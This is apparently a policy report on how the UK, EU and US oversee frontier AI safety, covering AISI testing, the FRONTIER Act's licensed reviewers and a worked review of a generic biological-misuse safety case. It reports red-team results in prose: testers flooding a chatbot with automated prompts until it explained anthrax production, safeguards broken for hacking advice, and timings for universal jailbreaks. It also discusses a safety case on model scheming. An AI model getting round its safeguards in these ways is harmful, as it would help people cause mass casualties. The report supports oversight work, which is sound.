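AISI examines what models can do and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. Narayan (2025), then a junior technology minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that by October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after.

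The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave a detailed answer. AISI's red team also took about six hours to break the safeguards of OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model and get hacking advice. The institute shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

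AISI published a more useful comparison in its December 2025 trends report. Its red team tested the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on a wide range of harmful questions. The team needed about ten minutes to find one for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

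This is good evidence that the newer safeguards were harder to beat, and also evidence that skilled people could still beat them in a working day. However, the misuse safety case allows for some successful attacks, and an expert team's first success provides only one point on the safety case's red-team curves.

A reviewer who wanted to use the six-hour result in a safety case would need some more details:

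- Six hours on the clock could mean 24 hours of work if four people took part throughout.
- The testers may have had information or account privileges that an ordinary user lacks.
- A technique that takes experts six hours to discover might take a novice ten minutes to copy.
- The company may have changed the safeguards since the test.

AISI tests models' cyber capabilities on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that a model must succeed 80 per cent of the time before AISI counts it as able to do tasks of a given length. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could do at this success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Two later models exceeded both trends.

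These figures show how quickly a generic approval could go out of date. If the length of tasks doubles every eight months, it grows almost threefold in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold (2<sup>12/4.7</sup> ≈ 5.9). A regulator that used the slower estimate to approve a safeguard for a year would allow for about half the growth that the faster one implies. Limiting the approval by measured capability would be safer than limiting it by time.

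AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. A generic safety case that used the capped score as its limit would understate what a determined attacker could do by spending more on computing.

### The limits of voluntary testing

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that in August Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

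Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. Mondaq called this "a first for a major model". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic might have made both decisions in good faith, for commercial reasons or under outside pressure. AISI could not have required Anthropic to submit the model, because it has no statutory power.

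The number 5.1 suggests a revision of an earlier model, so a rule on reusing earlier test results would have helped. Under the EU's Code, a developer that wants to skip outside evaluation must compare the new version with a reference model and defend the comparison in its Model Report. British law requires no such explanation. The public cannot know whether the earlier test results still applied.

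Other British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release on safety grounds, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September. Most laws that could apply to AI take effect only when somebody uses it, and they place responsibility more on the user than on the designer.

Voluntary testing let AISI start work in 2023 without waiting for legislation, and companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them. Developers have fixed safeguards after seeing AISI's results. But these benefits depend on good relations, and a tester that may lose access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A legal right of access would remove that worry, even if AISI seldom used it.

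### Staff, budgets and pay

AISI had roughly 100 employees in the spring of 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total included lawyers, economists, policy staff and administrators, and the office also has duties unrelated to frontier safety, which would leave far fewer people to examine a red-team exercise.

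Neither figure looks large compared with the equivalent of about 40 full-time staff that NuScale's first review may have needed. A review of that size would occupy two-fifths of AISI's staff. AI reviews should be much smaller, especially if they cover only one safeguard, but several developers may submit new models in the same month.

AISI's funding is easier to trace than the AI Office's. The government gave it £240 million in 2025 and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. With 100 employees, that annual budget is about £660,000 per person, so much of it presumably goes on computing, contractors and research grants.

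In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Budget confirmed the sum, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers.

The same package includes a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI and will not be a regulator. But a government that relies on developers for free access to their models may find it awkward to take enforcement action against them, so a regulator should pay for its own access.

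Pay limits make it harder to hire reviewers. In 2025 AISI advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance that made up more than half of the top package. This is high for the civil service but well below what senior researchers can earn at a frontier developer. The AI Office has hired technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's fixed pay grades, which leave managers little room to match an outside offer.

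Some people take the lower salary because they like the work. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. But a regulator can't count on finding dozens of people like him, and it will lose some to the companies they review. It could limit the damage by assigning two people to every important test and keeping the attack code and records in a form a successor can use.

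### What MPs recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to keep AISI as a technical body and create a separate regulator with legal powers. Its inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence next, followed by AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs agreed their report on 10 November and published it on 18 November.

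According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, the committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would also have to produce a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before deployment.

Each body would have a different job:

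| Body | Role under the committee's plan |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Decide which risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament |
| AISI | Supply technical evidence for those decisions |
| New regulator | Require independent verification, pause risky training or testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services |
| Developer | Prove its claims and report incidents and near misses |

In the misuse example, the developer could choose its own threshold T and then show that its assistant met it. Under the committee's plan, ministers would set the limit, and the developer would have to argue that its assistant stayed below it. Ministers might choose badly or avoid choosing, but voters would know who was responsible.

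The plan also separates testing from enforcement, so companies could keep talking to AISI's researchers without treating every conversation as part of a legal case. But the new regulator would have to understand AISI's results well enough to defend a refusal in court. It would therefore need its own technical staff, and would compete with AISI for the same few people.

A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This rule also makes sense for generic safety cases, provided someone defines "material", because frontier developers change their products too often for a regulator to reassess every adjustment. The regulator could set measurable limits in advance, such as a rise of more than two percentage points in the share of known attacks that get past a classifier.

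The plan is tougher on timing than the EU's arrangement, since independent scrutiny would come before deployment. It also covers systems during development, which would avoid the argument about whether the Hugging Face attack falls under the AI Act. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Britain could stop a company from offering a model to British customers, yet it would struggle to enforce an order to pause a training run in California.

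The committee hopes that Britain will export AI assurance as a service. A market for independent verification could supply reviewers that the government can't afford to employ, but the verification firms would depend on developers for repeat business, much as Thermal Science's laboratory depended on Thermal Science. The regulator could instead choose the verifier and bill the developer.

Ministers had been cautious about such proposals. In April, Narayan was asked about compulsory independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He answered that regulation of almost all AI systems should focus on how people use them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In August he said that legislation was possible if voluntary arrangements stopped working. On 23 September he wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of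 potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply would be due around 18 January 2027. It had apparently not published one by the start of December. However, the Budget sets aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another parliamentary committee that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, which they can decline. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards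 before the G20 meets in Miami.

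## The US plan for licensed private reviewers

A US House bill called the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private reviewers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each of the largest AI developers would hire an IVO to judge whether its safety measures were good enough. Congress has not passed the bill, so for now the main binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states.

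### What the states require

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining their safety standards and how they assess risk. Before deploying a model, they must also disclose their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state.

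A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply with SB 53 by disclosing that it used none. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable. They describe an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They call the law a critical first step but think California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. A reviewer can't do much with a claim like "we monitor for misuse", but can check "staff respond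 to every alert within an hour" against the alert log.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework without deciding whether the framework is adequate. Suppose the developer in the misuse example promises to patch every reported jailbreak within 30 days. The auditor compares the dates of last year's reports and patches, finds that the developer always met the deadline, and passes the developer. But if a novice can copy a jailbreak and get the dangerous answers in an afternoon, 30 days is far too long.

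| | Compliance audit | Judgement of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the example | Did the developer patch every jailbreak within 30 days? | Is 30 days soon enough? |
| Evidence | Reports, patch dates and staff records | Attack tests, and estimates of what novices could do in that time |
| Skills | Auditing, with some technical knowledge | Biology, security and knowledge of the model |
| What it can miss | A bad rule that everyone follows | A good rule that staff ignore |

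A compliance audit is still useful, and none of OpenAI's current agreements with outside assessors includes one. But if a developer can be punished only for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise very little. It would be hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise to patch jailbreaks "as soon as practicable".

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes both kinds of review, but only the largest companies would get both:

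| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
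| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the tiers as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, but the largest developers may not always have the most advanced models. A company that spent $2 billion and produced a model as dangerous as its bigger rivals' would need a compliance audit but no judgement of adequacy. The official running the scheme could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so capable models could drop out of the top tier as training costs fall.

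The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The bill would require none for the lowest tier.

The IVO's work would cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. This would avoid a dispute like the one in Europe over whether the AI Act applies to the Hugging Face attack.

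### Licensing a reviewer

To get a licence, an organisation would send a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official. The plan would describe:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use;
- how it would recommend fixes and check that developers had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

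The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular catastrophic risks.

These plans are the closest thing in the bill to generic safety cases. The government would approve a method once, and the IVO could then use it on several developers. If the method had no good test for models that hide their misbehaviour, every assessment would share that weakness. An IVO might also have a sound method for biological misuse and a poor one for sabotage. The Under Secretary should therefore write down the limits of each method, as NRC staff do for a topical report.

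Subcontracting could cause a similar problem. An IVO may hire specialists for part of an assessment, although it remains responsible for the result. If three IVOs used the same laboratory to test biological safeguards, their reports would appear independent but rely on one set of tests. Since applicants must name their proposed subcontractors, the Under Secretary could at least spot the overlap.

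An IVO would lose its licence if it lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete, or failed to follow its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This defence gives an IVO a good reason to record problems in writing, but it might also encourage IVOs to list many minor warnings, mainly to protect their licences.

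### Who pays, and who can sue

The bill explicitly bars compliance auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

The bill leaves most of the detail about IVOs to regulations. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The person in charge of each assessment must also certify that the IVO has no conflicts.

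The developer would still choose its IVO, so even if regulations banned payment for a favourable result, it could hire a more agreeable one next time. The Thermal Science case showed that an outside laboratory's report can give little assurance when the company being tested controls the work. The Under Secretary could make appointments last several years, so that a developer couldn't dismiss an IVO after one bad report. A cap on income from any one client would be harder to use. An IVO with no other work would need at least six clients to keep each below 20 per cent of its income, and there may not be many more than six very large developers.

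The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless IVO might lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is probably necessary, because a single disaster could cost far more than an assessment firm is worth. Limited liability with compulsory insurance would leave the IVO with more to lose, and an insurer might check its work too.

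### The standard an IVO would apply

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

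Suppose an assistant is expected to save 1,000 lives a year through medical research, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so a simple comparison favours releasing the assistant. But under Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year, the risk of an attack would be 100,000 times too high.

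An IVO could give extra weight to very large disasters and reject the assistant. The definition does not specify how to make the comparison, so two IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. IVOs would also have to estimate the benefits, which experts in jailbreaks or biology are not especially qualified to do, and the developer has a strong incentive to supply an optimistic forecast.

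Supporters could reply that a regulator should not ignore benefits, and that a fixed limit may be no easier to justify. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, favors combining one public standard with testing methods that can change. But the standard is so broad that the government would need to explain how to apply it. It could do this in the minimum requirements for assessments, which the Under Secretary must write within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

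### What happens to the findings

An IVO would have the right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. Developers could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. The access that OpenAI's current assessors get depends on what the company agreed to in their contracts.

The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't bargain over an earlier draft that only it had been required to receive. The next steps would be:

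1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended fixes.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because of new test results or a change to the model, it has seven days to report that. This is a much better way to reopen a review than the topical report procedure, under which the sponsor asks to withdraw its own report.

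The bill is weaker at making developers fix problems. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access, failing to respond or misrepresenting what it had done, but there is no specific penalty for not implementing an IVO's recommendation. A developer that promised a fix and never made it could face a misrepresentation claim, and a large developer could also be fined for breaking its own framework. Because the penalty is clearer for breaking a promise than for leaving a problem unfixed, developers again have a reason to draft cautiously.

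The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model posed a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. It would end sooner if the Secretary issued a final order, or seven days after the Secretary ruled on a developer's request for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Unless it said otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on that model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly fine-tuning the model.

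Suppose an IVO finds that the misuse assistant's added risk is three times T, with no sign that anyone is planning an attack. That may not count as an impending catastrophe. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the bill doesn't clearly give anyone the power to order a fix. The bill would also bar other federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these emergency orders. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier.

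### Can the government check the reviewers?

The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result or after a serious incident, but an IVO would carry it out. Government staff could read the original report and its supporting material, but the bill gives them no general right to test the model themselves, so private reviewers would do even the confirmatory analysis.

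Oversight of IVOs could also be hard to fund. The bill would let the Under Secretary charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, but it has no similar fee for licensing and supervising IVOs. The NRC, by contrast, charges sponsors for reviewing their topical reports.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs and examine their capacity, their independence and any barriers to new IVOs entering the market. It could recommend changes but could not license more IVOs or order assessments.

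Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before any assessment had taken place. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed one that could take on a client. The requirement would therefore not start until two years after the bill became law if the first licence took a year to issue, and it would never start if no organisation qualified.

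In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuse worries that a handful of approved assessors could become an expensive bottleneck and keep new developers out of the market. This concern is less serious because the bill does not require an IVO's approval to release a model, and new companies would be below the top tier at first. A shortage of assessors would be more likely to lead to hurried assessments, or leave a very large developer facing fines because it couldn't hire one.

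### The bill in December 2026

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have required IVO audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's top tier is narrower. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees the same day.

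Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte in September hoped for a November hearing and said the various AI bills could be combined for a December vote. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses starting in January.

The biggest disagreement is over state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. Illinois could therefore lose its audits before the first one is due.

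On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

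Any version Congress has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced. President Trump favours "self-policing", and the accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

### Review by government staff

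Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. According to amuse's paraphrase of a Washington Examiner report, he says third-party audits alone "do not meet the moment". Americans for Responsible Innovation also favours government examiners. OpenAI, whose lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models without approving them.

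CAISI, the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department, has a budget of about $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. NuScale's first review alone may have needed 40 people.

In 2026, the White House added to the demand for testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions an executive order on AI security that preceded the June draft of the bill. The administration now asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. A good red team could learn a lot in a month, but it would have little time to send written questions, wait for the answers and test the developer's fix.

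In the June draft, CAISI would also have certified the IVOs. The July bill gives that job to the Under Secretary and gives CAISI no role in the scheme. This spares a small centre some work, but the officials licensing private testers might not be the government's own testers, and they could easily be impressed by a plan that an experienced red-teamer would reject.

A CAISI that only did evaluations could repeat an IVO's tests and publish or privately report any differences in the results, without having to decide whether society should accept the risk. But developers could ignore its findings unless another official had the power to act on them.

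### Would private reviewers be better?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that private organisations would bring expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. They can pay more than the civil service and hire without waiting for a government budget. An IVO with several clients could also compare developers' methods, and competition between IVOs might lead to better tests.

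IVOs would still recruit from the same small group of experts as developers and governments. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves shows bias, but a strict rule against past industry ties could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The bill's timetable also weakens the claim of speed, since private assessments might not become compulsory for about two years.

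Competition may not favour the best reviewer either, because a developer might prefer a lenient one. Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work fails, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose that one IVO's clients have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a more lenient IVO's clients have a 2 per cent chance. Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 95 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. The government could not tell the two IVOs apart by waiting for disasters, so it would have to examine their work.

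Government reviewers would not depend on developers for their income, and they could build up knowledge of every company. They could still come under political pressure. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and would answer to a president opposed to anything that might hold the industry back. Private reviewers with secure appointments might sometimes find it easier to report unfavorable findings.

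Using private reviewers is therefore reasonable, but only if the government keeps enough skill and legal access to check them. It would only need to repeat a sample of their tests. If an IVO ran 100 tests and got ten wrong, government staff who repeated five at random would have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. Repeating 20 would raise that to about 90 per cent. A small team could do this for a few assessments each year, but under the July bill it would first have to ask the developer for permission to use the model.

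## A worked example: reviewing a generic case for safeguards against biological misuse

No regulator is publicly known to have approved a generic AI safety case, so the review below is an illustration. Suppose four developers, working through an industry group, write one case claiming that a shared set of safeguards keeps the risk of biological misuse acceptable for seven of their models and for later models of the same class. The companies, the models and any number without a named source are imaginary. The structure comes from the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which covers one developer and one assistant.

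### What the industry group submits

All seven models could help a novice, so the group cannot use an inability argument. It has to write what Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a control safety case. The group's case relies on identity checks, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily patching. Each model also has refusal training, but the group leaves that out of the case because it differs between models.

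The top claim is that the seven assistants together add fewer than two expected deaths a year, so T is 2. Five claims support it, and all of them must be true:

| Claim | What the group says | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | The models can push risk above T only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| Red team | The red team got past the safeguards faster than novices would | Attack records from two models |
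| Risk estimate | The uplift model does not understate the risk | Experts' estimates |
| Repair | Every developer can fix or restrict its assistant within a month | Written procedures |
| Coverage | Results from the two tested models hold for all seven | Benchmark scores and shared settings |

The first four claims follow Clymer and colleagues. The coverage claim is what makes the case generic, and it has the thinnest evidence.

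### Is the submission complete?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much a developer can leave out of a careful safety case. It examined Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure, but they had to write their own definition of "severe harm" because it had none. They could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

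An acceptance review would have caught all three problems in the first few days. The checklist below draws on that review and on *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. In the guide, ONR now also expects authors to disclose where they used AI to write or analyse a case.

| The submission must include | Return it if |
|---|---|
| The decision it supports | The group can't say which checks approval would let a developer skip |
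| A value for T and a definition of the harm | T applies to each model separately |
| The class of models, with a measured limit on their abilities | It refers only to "similar models" |
| The whole system, including tools, classifiers and accounts | It describes only the model |
| Every red-team member's hours and results | It gives only averages |
| A register of assumptions and the basis for each | No entry explains what would show the assumption to be false |
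| Known weaknesses | The list is empty |
| Any use of AI in preparing the case | Nobody has checked the material that AI produced |
| An expiry date and the events that would end approval | The authors promise only to update it "if necessary" |

T has to apply to all seven models together because a novice can choose among them. If six models are hard to misuse and one is easy, the average is a poor measure of the risk.

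### Six gaps and six questions

The reviewers now draft their evaluation and leave holes where the evidence runs out, as NRC staff do. Each unfinished sentence leads to one request for additional information:

| Unfinished sentence in the draft | Question to the industry group |
|---|---|
| "No other pathway could push risk above T because..." | List every pathway your experts considered, who rejected each one and why. Include the views of any expert who disagreed. |
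| "The red team was faster than a novice would be because..." | Supply the hours, pay terms and full results of every member, including anyone you removed. Did any of them hold shares in a developer? |
| "The safeguards were no stronger in the test than in normal use because..." | During the test you patched after every three successful requests. Explain why a novice would gain nothing from a fourth on the same day, or repeat the test with daily patching. |
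| "The uplift model does not understate the risk because..." | Recalculate the risk with twice as many attempts, and with attempts bunched together after a jailbreak becomes public. Which input changes the result most? |
| "Each developer can act within a month because..." | For each developer's last ten serious jailbreaks, give the dates of discovery, repair and retesting. Who has the authority to restrict access? |
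| "The results apply to the five untested models because..." | For all seven models, supply ability scores without safeguards, classifier versions and settings, and a list of tools. Which pairing of model and safeguards is weakest, and why did you not test it? |

The pathway question matters because experts can agree on a false premise. DeepMind assumed in its case that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the outside reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. They recommend that reviewers list the pathways to harm themselves and compare their list with the developer's.

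The question about the red team comes from a detail in the published example. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for beating the safeguards, bar them from holding shares in the developer, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Dropping weak attackers makes the results more conservative. But the developer could also remove the strongest attackers, and the regulator would need the full list of contractors to tell which it had done.

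The way the developer patches jailbreaks could undermine the whole test. In the published example, the developer patches every 24 hours in normal use. During the test it also patches after every three successful requests, because otherwise a red-teamer who found one jailbreak could use it on the entire list of requests in an afternoon. The stated justification is that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

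The group might answer some questions in a day and need months for others, so the order matters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest starting with doubts about the logic of the argument, then turning to those that would force large changes if they proved right. They rank the rest by a score that rises with the chance that the doubt is justified and with its effect on overall confidence, and falls with the effort needed to settle it. Here the pathway and coverage questions should come first. On the British scale they would probably count as observations, while the others could start as queries. Until the group resolves a doubt, Barrett and colleagues treat the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.

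### What the regulator tests for itself

The regulator starts its own tests when it accepts the case, without waiting for the answers.

The regulator's red team attacks the most capable of the five models and the one with the loosest classifier settings, neither of which the group tested. Some testers use ordinary customer accounts so that the developers can't easily recognise them. The regulator's biologists write the questions and keep them secret. Where they can, they use harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions, so that leaked test records would not help anyone.

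Testers may be able to find the answers to stand-in questions elsewhere. To get around this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving testers the answers at the start and seeing whether they can get the assistant to produce them. Testers then know at once when the assistant is wrong, which makes their job easier than a novice's and the result more conservative. Graders have to watch for testers who feed the assistant the answer and ask it to repeat the text.

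In a second test, the regulator collects jailbreaks that any of the four developers has patched and tries them on all seven models. If a jailbreak that one developer has patched still works on another developer's model, the safeguards are less alike than the group claims.

The regulator also reruns the uplift model with its own red-team results. The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice would need 20 days to get through the necessary requests with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 100. After 120 days, the novice has the same chance of success that they would otherwise have had after 20. The added risk is then

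*attempts per year × deaths per success × (average chance of success with the assistant − average chance without it)*.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and a success would kill 5,000 people:

| Time a novice invests | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the assistants | With them, using the group's red-team results | With them, using the regulator's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
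| One month | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | 25% | 0.010% | 0.014% | 0.020% |
| Two years | 5% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| Weighted average | | 0.0075% | 0.0095% | 0.0125% |

On the group's figures, the assistants add 0.002 percentage points to the average chance of success, or one expected death a year. On the regulator's figures, they add 0.005 points, or 2.5 expected deaths a year, which is above T. Both calculations are correct, but the figures differ because the regulator's team attacked the model with the loosest settings and got past the safeguards sooner.

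The group could tighten that model's settings and ask for a retest, or remove the model from the case. Either way, the regulator should treat both figures as rough. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values.

### How confidence combines

Suppose the group tightens the settings, the retest goes well, and the reviewers now judge each of the five claims 95 per cent likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

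0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77.

Five claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, therefore give only about 77 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues call this the product method. They also use a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Five doubts of 5 per cent make 25 per cent, so confidence is at least 75 per cent, even if the claims are not independent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the reviewers would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each claim. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components. Each component needed 99.3 per cent confidence, which they thought would be extremely difficult to reach.

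The remaining 23 per cent is doubt about the argument, not the chance of an attack. If the top claim is false, the true added risk might be 2.1 expected deaths a year or 200.

The five claims are unlikely to be independent, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research can lie behind several parts of a case. In this example, the same experts chose the pathway, wrote the test questions and estimated the inputs to the uplift model. If they misunderstood how a novice would work, several claims could fail together. What this does to the total depends on whether the reviewers had already allowed for it:

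- Suppose they had. Of the 5 per cent doubt about each claim, 4 points come from the chance that the experts were wrong about everything, and about 1 point is specific to that claim. The total is then 0.96 × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 91 per cent. Confidence is higher than 77 per cent because the doubts overlap.
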